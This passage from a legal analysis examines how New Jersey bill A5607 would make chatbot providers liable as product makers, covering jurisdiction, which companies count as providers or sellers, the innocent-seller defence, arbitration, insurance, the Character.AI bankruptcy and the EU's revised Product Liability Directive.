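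Under the federal bill, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, or breach of an express warranty, or could be held strictly liable. For a design claim, the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, much as in New Jersey. Plaintiffs could also use circumstantial evidence to show a defect if the harm was the kind that a defect ordinarily causes. These provisions follow ordinary product law, so the bill is closer to the narrow reading of Section 4 than to absolute liability. The woman who got botulism after following an answer that no known method could have prevented would probably lose a design claim under the federal bill but could win under the broad reading of New Jersey's.

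In other respects the federal bill favours plaintiffs. A developer could not presume that a risk was obvious to users under 18. The bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even over an earlier injury, and Barnes & Thornburg say this may violate due process. It would also make some terms in user agreements unenforceable, including those that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. New Jersey has less freedom to restrict such terms, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration clauses, and these clauses can keep a user's claim out of court.

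Barnes & Thornburg read the AI LEAD Act's classification of AI systems as ruling out immunity under Section 230. That would help a plaintiff suing under the federal Act, but not necessarily one suing under Section 4, since Section 230 would still restrict state law unless Congress amended it. As introduced, the AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. New Jersey could probably keep Section 4, although providers might argue that liability without a defect conflicts with the federal design standard. The federal bill will lapse in January with the others unless Congress passes it first.

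### Companies and users outside New Jersey

A New Jersey court also needs jurisdiction over the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so a plaintiff would normally have to show that the claim relates to the company's activities in New Jersey. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Ford could be sued in states where it had extensively marketed its cars and the accidents had occurred, even though it had sold those particular cars elsewhere. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions to New Jersey residents would have trouble distinguishing that case if its chatbot injured one of them in the state.

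Eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI, the largest provider, on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The filings suggest that the states expect to establish jurisdiction, though they do not prove that each court has it. Chambers also sees signs in Illinois that product defendants will find it harder to escape a case on procedural grounds such as jurisdiction.

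A small foreign developer would have a better defence. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a New Jersey worker's claim against the English manufacturer of a metal-cutting machine that had seriously injured his hand. The manufacturer had sold its machines through an American distributor, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. A foreign developer could make a similar argument if it published a free model online and another company used that model in a chatbot sold in New Jersey. The bill's clause on indirect distribution would not defeat this argument, because the limit on jurisdiction comes from the Constitution.

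The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred from it that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Section 4 would treat a provider in Newark and one in San Francisco alike. It could still affect chatbots everywhere if companies built to the strictest state's standard, as Ross Barnes predicted to Giella, but that effect probably wouldn't make it invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though most of the affected farms were in other states. New Jersey would have a much weaker case if it tried to govern a conversation between an Ohio user and a California company.

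It is unclear whether the bill attempts this, and Pizarro lists geographic scope among the questions still open when the committee approved it. The Illinois General Assembly's version defines "user" as "any natural person, regardless of age", with no residence requirement. EPIC describes the New Jersey bill as helping "New Jerseyans" harmed by chatbots. That description suggests a narrower purpose, but it would not limit the bill's text.

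If the bill did not specify which state's law applies, New Jersey courts would probably decide this as they ordinarily do in injury cases. They presume that the law of the place of injury applies, unless another state has a closer connection to the dispute.

| User and place of injury | Likely position under Section 4 |
|---|---|
| New Jersey resident, injured at home | Covered |
| New York resident, injured while working in Newark | Probably covered, unless the bill protects only residents |
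| New Jersey resident, injured on holiday in Florida | Uncertain; the presumption favours Florida law, but the conversation may have begun in New Jersey |
| Ohio resident, injured in Ohio | Almost certainly not covered |

The sponsors could settle most of this by limiting Section 4 to injuries that occur in New Jersey, with or without an extension to residents who are injured elsewhere after using a chatbot in the state.

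## Which companies would be liable and what would change for them

A chatbot on a shop's website is often the work of several companies. One trained the model, another may have adapted it, and the shop put its own name on the result. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* warns that under a New York proposal, it could be hard to tell which of these companies owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, and harder to divide liability among them. New Jersey's bill would largely avoid the first problem because its definition of a provider seems to cover them all, but courts would still have to decide how to divide liability.

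### Who would count as a provider

Giella's account suggests that A5607 keeps the model bill's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes available a chatbot. OpenAI is clearly a provider of ChatGPT.

Suppose a hardware shop's support bot runs on a model that the shop pays a developer to use. The shop is a provider because it makes the bot available to customers, even if it wrote none of the software. The developer could argue that it created only the model and that the shop created the chatbot. The model bill from Fairplay and its partners gives this argument some support, because it defines a "model" separately, as the system "underlying a chatbot", and makes a provider liable for injuries caused through "its chatbot". But a model trained for conversation can already hold one, and the shop may have added only a name and a page of instructions.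 A court would probably treat the developer as a provider too, because otherwise the clause on indirect distribution would have little effect in the cases where it matters most.

An app store distributes chatbot apps in the ordinary sense of the word. The phrase "otherwise making available" is broader and could cover an employer that gives its staff a chatbot, or a teacher who sets one up for a class. The model's definition refers to any "person" and doesn't require that person to be a business. A judge might limit the phrase to people who take an active part in supplying the chatbot, since internet providers and phone makers would otherwise qualify.

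It is less clear whether publishers of open weights would be liable. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and releasing them lets anyone download and run the model. A file of weights cannot converse until someone loads it into other software, so the publisher can fairly argue that it released a model and not a chatbot. That argument is weaker if the publisher trained the model for conversation and supplied a chat program with it. If an unrelated party then removes the safeguards and offers the altered version to the public, it is difficult to call that version the publisher's chatbot.

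The model's definition of a chatbot requires it to simulate conversation. A search engine that writes an answer and takes follow-up questions does this, but one that only returns a list of links doesn't. A search engine that puts a single paragraph of AI-written text above the links is harder to classify. NetChoice argued that the same definition in the Illinois bill could arguably extend to a Spotify playlist description or a GPS prompt. The objection that the definition has no clear limit is reasonable, though those examples are a stretch because neither involves an exchange with the user. McQue reported in September 2026 that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption protects a company more than a defence does, because it can end a case before anyone examines the injury.

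### Manufacturers, sellers and the Amazon cases

The Products Liability Act covers only manufacturers and product sellers. Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs, makes, packages or labels a product "or component of a product". A seller that presents itself to users as the manufacturer also counts as one. A product seller is anyone who sells, leases, distributes, markets or maintains a product, or otherwise helps to place it on the market, "in the course of a business conducted for that purpose".

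That last phrase could help the hardware shop, which sells hammers and paint and gives its support bot away. The shop might deny being in the business of supplying chatbots. As Norris McLaughlin's *Amazon Can Have Products Liability as a “Product Seller”* explains, the Act also excludes some people from the definition of a seller, including professionals who supply a product incidentally while providing their skill or judgment, and people who act only in a financial capacity. A therapist who recommends a chatbot during treatment might come under the first exclusion, and a bank that financed the chatbot's developer might come under the second.

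Courts have not settled how much a middleman must do to count as a seller, and two federal rulings on Amazon support opposite answers. In the earlier case, a woman in Farmingdale bought a $12.29 replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong company trading as E-Life. Amazon stored the battery in Virginia, boxed it, shipped it, took the payment and kept $4.86 in fees. Weeks later, a fire started on the bed where she had left the laptop charging, and the house burned. Her family's insurer blamed the battery and sued Amazon.

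In *Allstate New Jersey Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc*, Wolfson (2018) called whether Amazon was the seller of a battery "a close question" and ruled for Amazon. She held that a company must exercise control over a product to be its seller. E-Life had chosen the battery, set its price and supplied the listing, while Amazon had only stored and moved a finished package. The buyer's belief that she was dealing with Amazon made no difference. In 2022, however, another federal court found that Amazon "was in the business of selling hoverboards" and was therefore a product seller, according to Norris McLaughlin. Neither ruling binds New Jersey state courts.

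An app store resembles Amazon in the battery case in some ways. It lists other companies' products and takes a share of the price, and the chatbot usually runs on the developer's servers. But a store that reviews each app and can remove it has more control than a warehouse. If a court held that the Act did not cover the store, the store could still face claims over its own conduct, such as rating a sexual role-play app suitable for twelve-year-olds. Chambers reports that a court in talc litigation held that a trade association was not a seller. The same court held that the Act did not displace negligence and fraud claims about what the association had said and concealed.

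| Company | Provider under the model's definition? | Position under the Products Liability Act, if chatbots are products |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own chatbot | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Developer that supplies a model to a shop | Probably | Probably a manufacturer, at least of a component |
| Shop with a support bot | Yes | Possibly a seller, or a manufacturer if it presents the bot as its own |
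| App store | Probably | Uncertain; depends on control |
| Publisher of open weights | Uncertain | Uncertain, particularly if it charges nothing |
| Search engine with conversational answers | Probably | Manufacturer |

Component makers have some protection not shown in the table. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to hold a fabricator strictly liable for a metal tank that became dangerous only after others built it into a larger system without safety devices. A model developer could cite the case if its model was sound and the shop had switched off a filter.

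### The innocent-seller defence

A shop that only resells a defective product can often get out of the lawsuit early. Under Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024), a seller that files an affidavit (a sworn statement) correctly identifying the manufacturer is "relieved of all strict liability claims", with exceptions. The car-parts chain Pep Boys sought dismissal this way in a suit over defective heat-sealed packaging, according to Goldberg Segalla. Even the manufacturer did not identify the defect until it commissioned further tests after the accident.

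According to Wolfson, a seller can still be liable if it had significant control over the design in a way related to the defect, created the defect, or knew or should have known about it. The same is true if the manufacturer has no known presence in the United States, or is bankrupt and its estate cannot pay.

A shop with a chatbot could lose the defence under any of the exceptions. Its written instructions to the chatbot are a form of control over the design. Its chat logs may contain earlier complaints, which would make it hard for the shop to claim ignorance. If it runs a free model from a foreign laboratory with no American office, the defence fails whatever the shop did. The affidavit could also be difficult for a shop that bought its chatbot from a software vendor, because it may not know whose model was running on the day of the conversation.

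Only sellers can use the affidavit defence, and a shop that puts its own name on a chatbot may count as a manufacturer instead. In *Smith v. Alza Corp.*, a New Jersey appeals court treated a company that only packaged and labelled a product as a manufacturer, according to Duane Morris' *Expansion of Strict Liability in New Jersey to Packagers and Labelers* (2008). A shop that calls its bot "Hank from Harbor Hardware" and never mentions the developer has similarly put its own label on another company's product.

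Whether A5607 would preserve the innocent-seller defence depends largely on how a court reads Section 4. On the narrow reading the defence should survive, because the affidavit is available in "any product liability action against a product seller", and the bill would place chatbots within such actions. If the bill has a clause preserving existing defences, that would strengthen the point. On the broad reading the defence could well fail, because the bill would make a provider liable despite all reasonable care in designing *and distributing* a chatbot, and an innocent seller is a careful distributor. A seller could reply that the affidavit depends on having a manufacturer to sue, not on the seller's care. That argument is reasonable, but the sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

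Other legislators have proposed basing a business's liability on what it did. According to Warnick, Illinois's Senate Bill 3590 would treat a business that deploys an AI system as its developer only if the business substantially changes the system or causes harm by deliberately misusing it contrary to an express warranty. The federal AI LEAD Act takes a similar approach, according to UIC Law Library. Under such rules, a hardware shop could use a standard support bot without being liable for the model, but an injured customer might have nobody to collect from if the developer became insolvent.

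### One claim against a shop and a developer

During a winter power cut, a customer asks the hardware shop's bot whether he can heat his closed garage with a charcoal grill. The bot says he can if he leaves a window slightly open. Carbon monoxide damages his brain, and a jury sets his loss at $3 million. In this example, he was not at fault and the grill had no defect.

Suppose both companies contributed to the harm, the developer because its model gave this answer more often than a feasible alternative would have, and the shop because it had told the bot never to discourage a purchase. The jury assigns each company a percentage of the responsibility. Under New Jersey's comparative negligence statute, a defendant with 60 percent or more may have to pay the whole award, while a defendant with less owes only its own share.

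| Developer's share / shop's share | Most he can collect from the developer | Most he can collect from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | $3 million | $900,000 |
| 55% / 45% | $1.65 million | $1.35 million |
| 30% / 70% | $900,000 | $3 million |

The customer never receives more than $3 million in total. In the first row, he would probably collect everything from the developer, which could then recover $900,000 from the shop through what lawyers call contribution. The percentages matter far more if one company is insolvent. If the developer in the first row has no money, the customer gets $900,000 from the shop and loses the other $2.1 million.

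If the shop only offered the bot under the developer's name and the affidavit were unavailable, the older rule would apply. Under that rule, every company in the chain of distribution is liable to the injured person, even if it did nothing wrong and only passed the product along. The shop could then seek indemnity (full reimbursement) from the developer. In *Promaulayko v. Johns Manville* (1989), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed such claims to pass up the chain towards the source of the product. The affidavit exists partly to spare innocent retailers the expense of seeking indemnity.

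On the broad reading, a jury might have no fault to divide, because neither company was careless and the bot had no defect. It would have to compare how much each company contributed to the injury, which is close to guesswork when one trained the model and the other offered it to the customer. If the jury split responsibility evenly, each would owe $1.5 million.

The companies can use contracts to shift liability among themselves. According to Wolfson, Amazon's agreement with E-Life required the seller to reimburse Amazon for claims over the seller's products and, once its sales passed a threshold, to carry insurance that named Amazon. A large AI developer could demand similar terms from a shop, or cap what it owes the shop at a year's fees. If those fees were $60,000 and a court enforced the cap, a shop that had paid a customer $3 million would recover only $60,000. The contract would not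 affect the customer's own claim against the developer, because he never signed it. But a small business would be paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect, which is roughly the opposite of what the bill's supporters want.

### Fewer early dismissals

Warnick names three arguments that have won defendants early dismissal from product liability cases: that the item is not a product, that the seller was innocent, and that the court has no jurisdiction. Section 4 would remove the first argument for chatbots and might weaken the second. It could not change the constitutional limits on jurisdiction or remove any defence based on federal law.

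On the narrow reading, providers could still get poorly pleaded design claims dismissed. According to Chambers, the court in *Vicente*, a recent New Jersey federal case, dismissed such a claim after the plaintiff had twice failed to propose a safer design or weigh the product's risks. A chatbot user who pleaded only that the bot had hurt him would have his claim dismissed for the same reason. On the broad reading, he would not have to plead anything about the chatbot's design.

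If a court doesn't dismiss a lawsuit early, the plaintiff can demand test results, internal messages and records of earlier complaints, and the provider has to pay lawyers and engineers to find them. A provider may settle a doubtful claim to avoid that expense.

The effect on small claims may be modest, however, because the model bill lets users recover legal fees only for breaches of its privacy and disclosure rules, not under its liability section. If New Jersey kept that arrangement, a person with a $15,000 injury would still struggle to find a lawyer, because experts on language models could cost more than the claim is worth. Warnick argues that the legal fees available under the Illinois bill, by contrast, make many more disputes worth pursuing.

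### What evidence of care would still be good for

A provider would still have strong reasons to keep records of its testing. On the narrow reading, the records would help show that no safer design was practical, or that a warning matched what the company knew. They could also lower the provider's share of responsibility when another company is a defendant. On the broad reading, they would not defeat the basic claim, but they could help the provider dispute causation, for example by showing that the chatbot almost never gives the answer the user says he followed.

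Careful testing would help a provider most in defending against punitive damages. A New Jersey court can award them only if clear and convincing evidence shows that the defendant acted with malice or with wanton and willful disregard for people it might harm. State law generally caps them at five times the compensatory damages or $350,000, whichever is greater, so the customer with the $3 million injury could seek up to $15 million more. A provider that tested for dangerous heating advice and tried to prevent it has a good defense, unlike one that never responded when its engineers reported the problem.

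The Products Liability Act bars punitive damages for some products that the federal Food and Drug Administration has approved. According to Chambers, a court held in *Hrymoc* that this exemption does not cover medical devices cleared through the agency's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is similar to one already on sale. General-purpose chatbots go through no comparable approval, and under *Hrymoc* even a medical chatbot cleared through 510(k) would not be exempt.

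Testing also creates evidence for plaintiffs. The bill's monthly assessments would produce dated records of the risks a provider knew about, which plaintiffs' lawyers would request first. Testing less thoroughly to avoid creating this evidence, as some companies might be tempted to do, would be a poor strategy on the narrow reading. Under *Feldman*, a court could still treat the company as having known of the danger, and the company would have lost the chance to fix it.

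### Terms of service and arbitration

Software companies usually offer their products "as is" and disclaim liability in the terms that users accept. Such clauses have fared poorly in New Jersey product cases. According to New Jersey Courts, *Henningsen*, the case about the Plymouth that hit a wall, meant that manufacturers could no longer use "tightly worded express warranties as a shield". Warnick expects classifying chatbots as products to have the same effect on their "as-is" terms.

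New Jersey courts enforce some waivers. In *Stelluti v. Casapenn Enterprises* (2010), the state Supreme Court upheld a gym's waiver against a member who was hurt when the handlebars came off an exercise bike. But courts there consider, among other things, whether the business is trying to escape a legal duty. Section 4 would expressly impose a duty, so a waiver of it would probably fail. The bill could make this certain by barring such waivers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), provisions in New York, Virginia and Washington would create liability for certain harms to minors that a company cannot disclaim. The accounts of A5607 do not mention a similar provision.

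Arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury, would protect providers better than liability waivers. In *Atalese v. U.S. Legal Services Group* (2014), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a consumer arbitration clause must explain that the customer is giving up the right to go to court, a requirement that a competent lawyer can easily meet. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), which involved a twelve-year-old injured at a skateboard park, the court refused to enforce his mother's waiver of his injury claim but enforced her agreement to arbitrate it.

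An arbitrator would still have to apply Section 4, so an injured user would still benefit from the stricter rule. The provider would avoid a jury and keep the dispute private, so the public would learn less about what went wrong. If most claims went to arbitration, the courts might also take many years to settle whether Section 4 requires a defect, since arbitrators' decisions bind only the parties. Some claims could still go to court, though, because a teenager who signed up alone can often void the contract, and a neighbour attacked by a user would never have agreed to arbitrate.

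### Insurance

A hardware shop would normally rely on its general liability policy to pay a claim like the one over the garage. Insurers had begun limiting that kind of cover before A5607 existed. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point. These steps show that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but not how many shops' policies now do so. Some shops may be surprised to find an exclusion when they claim.

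Insurers mainly fear that one fault could cause many losses at once. Shop fires are mostly independent of each other, but a bad update to a popular model could injure customers of a thousand businesses in the same week. That risk exists without Section 4, but the section would make each of those injuries more expensive to insure, particularly on the broad reading, where good engineering would not defeat a claim.

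In 2025 a company called Armilla began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy would help the shop if an update made its chatbot worse. It would help less under absolute liability, because a provider could owe damages for a rare answer even if the chatbot performed as expected. Large developers can also set aside their own money for damages, which a shop with eight employees cannot do.

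### Character.AI and the value of a judgment

Investors once valued Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, at more than $1 billion. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported that month. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's announcement. The sale still needed court approval. The service is to keep running under its new owner.

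Whether or not the lawsuits caused the failure, the result for injured users is much the same. A bankruptcy normally halts pending suits, and people with injury claims are usually paid only after lenders who hold collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy. A buyer at this kind of auction commonly takes the business free of earlier claims. Suppose eight families each held a $10 million judgment against a company that sold for $32 million. Even if the full price went to them, they would receive 40 cents on the dollar, and in practice they would get less unless the company had insurance.

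No liability rule can change that. Section 4 might help by letting claimants also sue a distributor or business partner, which may still be solvent. The innocent-seller exception for bankrupt manufacturers works the same way. If the developer of the hardware shop's model went bankrupt and its estate could not pay, the shop would lose the protection of its affidavit. Retailers would therefore have good reason to check a chatbot supplier's finances as well as its safety record. New Jersey could also require providers to carry insurance, as it requires of drivers, though small providers might currently be unable to find an insurer willing to cover them.

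### How providers might respond

Some evidence already suggests that injury suits lead to stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT days after the Raine family sued in August 2025, and Character.AI said that October that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies acted under existing law, and both were also under pressure from regulators and reporters. Their changes are good evidence that providers react to claims over deaths, but they don't show how much further a stricter liability rule would push providers.

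Better safeguards require providers to read conversations, which seems to conflict with the bill's privacy rules. The model bill from Fairplay and its partners makes exceptions for this work. Its definition of profiling excludes processing chat logs for user safety, and its definition of training excludes testing for risks and making changes to address them. If New Jersey's sponsors dropped these exceptions, a provider could be liable for failing to detect a suicidal user even though the law limited how it could look for one.

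Chatbots would probably refuse more questions, particularly medical ones. More companies would also be likely to set age limits, since a minor's claim is harder to defeat with a contract or by arguing that the user was at fault.

The bill is less likely to raise prices than the debate over it suggests. New Jersey has just under 3 percent of the country's population, and subscriptions usually cost the same in every state. If absolute liability added $1.20 a year for each New Jersey user, as in the earlier cost example, a provider that spread this across all its American users would need to charge each about four cents more a year. Users in other states would pay most of the cost of protecting those in New Jersey. Prices would change noticeably only if other states passed similar laws. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, though most do not resemble Section 4.

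Some companies might stop offering chatbots in New Jersey. Warnick, who defends companies for a living, notes that businesses have left Illinois and that its litigation climate is among the reasons commonly given, but supplies no figures. Better evidence comes from online services that have blocked whole states. Pornhub's owner cut off Texas in 2024 over an age-verification law, and the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 for a similar reason. Those laws imposed duties that applied to every visit, whereas Section 4 would cost a provider nothing until someone was hurt. OpenAI and Google would be unlikely to give up more than nine million potential customers over it. The hardware shop might well drop its bot, which saves some staff time but earns nothing directly.

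Ross Barnes told Giella that companies would build to the strictest state's standard. That is plausible for rules with a specific requirement to meet, such as an age check or an hourly notice. It is less convincing for absolute liability, because no design would satisfy the law. A provider could only reduce injuries until further reductions cost more than the damages they would avoid.

### The European Union's revised directive

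The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It classifies software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. A manufacturer can be liable even if it took care, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The requirement to prove a defect makes the directive close to the narrow reading of Section 4.

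The directive makes claims easier to prove than ordinary American product law does. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, though the company may rebut the presumption. The customer in the garage would have to show that the bot's advice probably resulted from a defect, without having to explain how the developer trained its model. The developer, which has the records, would then have to prove otherwise.

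The directive settles several questions that A5607 leaves open. Medically recognised harm to psychological health counts as damage, so a user with psychosis but no bodily injury could claim. In New Jersey, *Sinclair* makes that uncertain. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. A distributor is generally liable only if it fails to identify the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of being asked, which resembles New Jersey's affidavit. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to believe it is supplying the product itself, a belief that made no difference in the Amazon battery case.

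Providers could still contest liability under European law. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product, so the dispute over whether a chatbot's advice is a product or information could arise there too. Companies also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it in some circumstances. Under the broad reading of Section 4, a provider in New Jersey would have no such defence.
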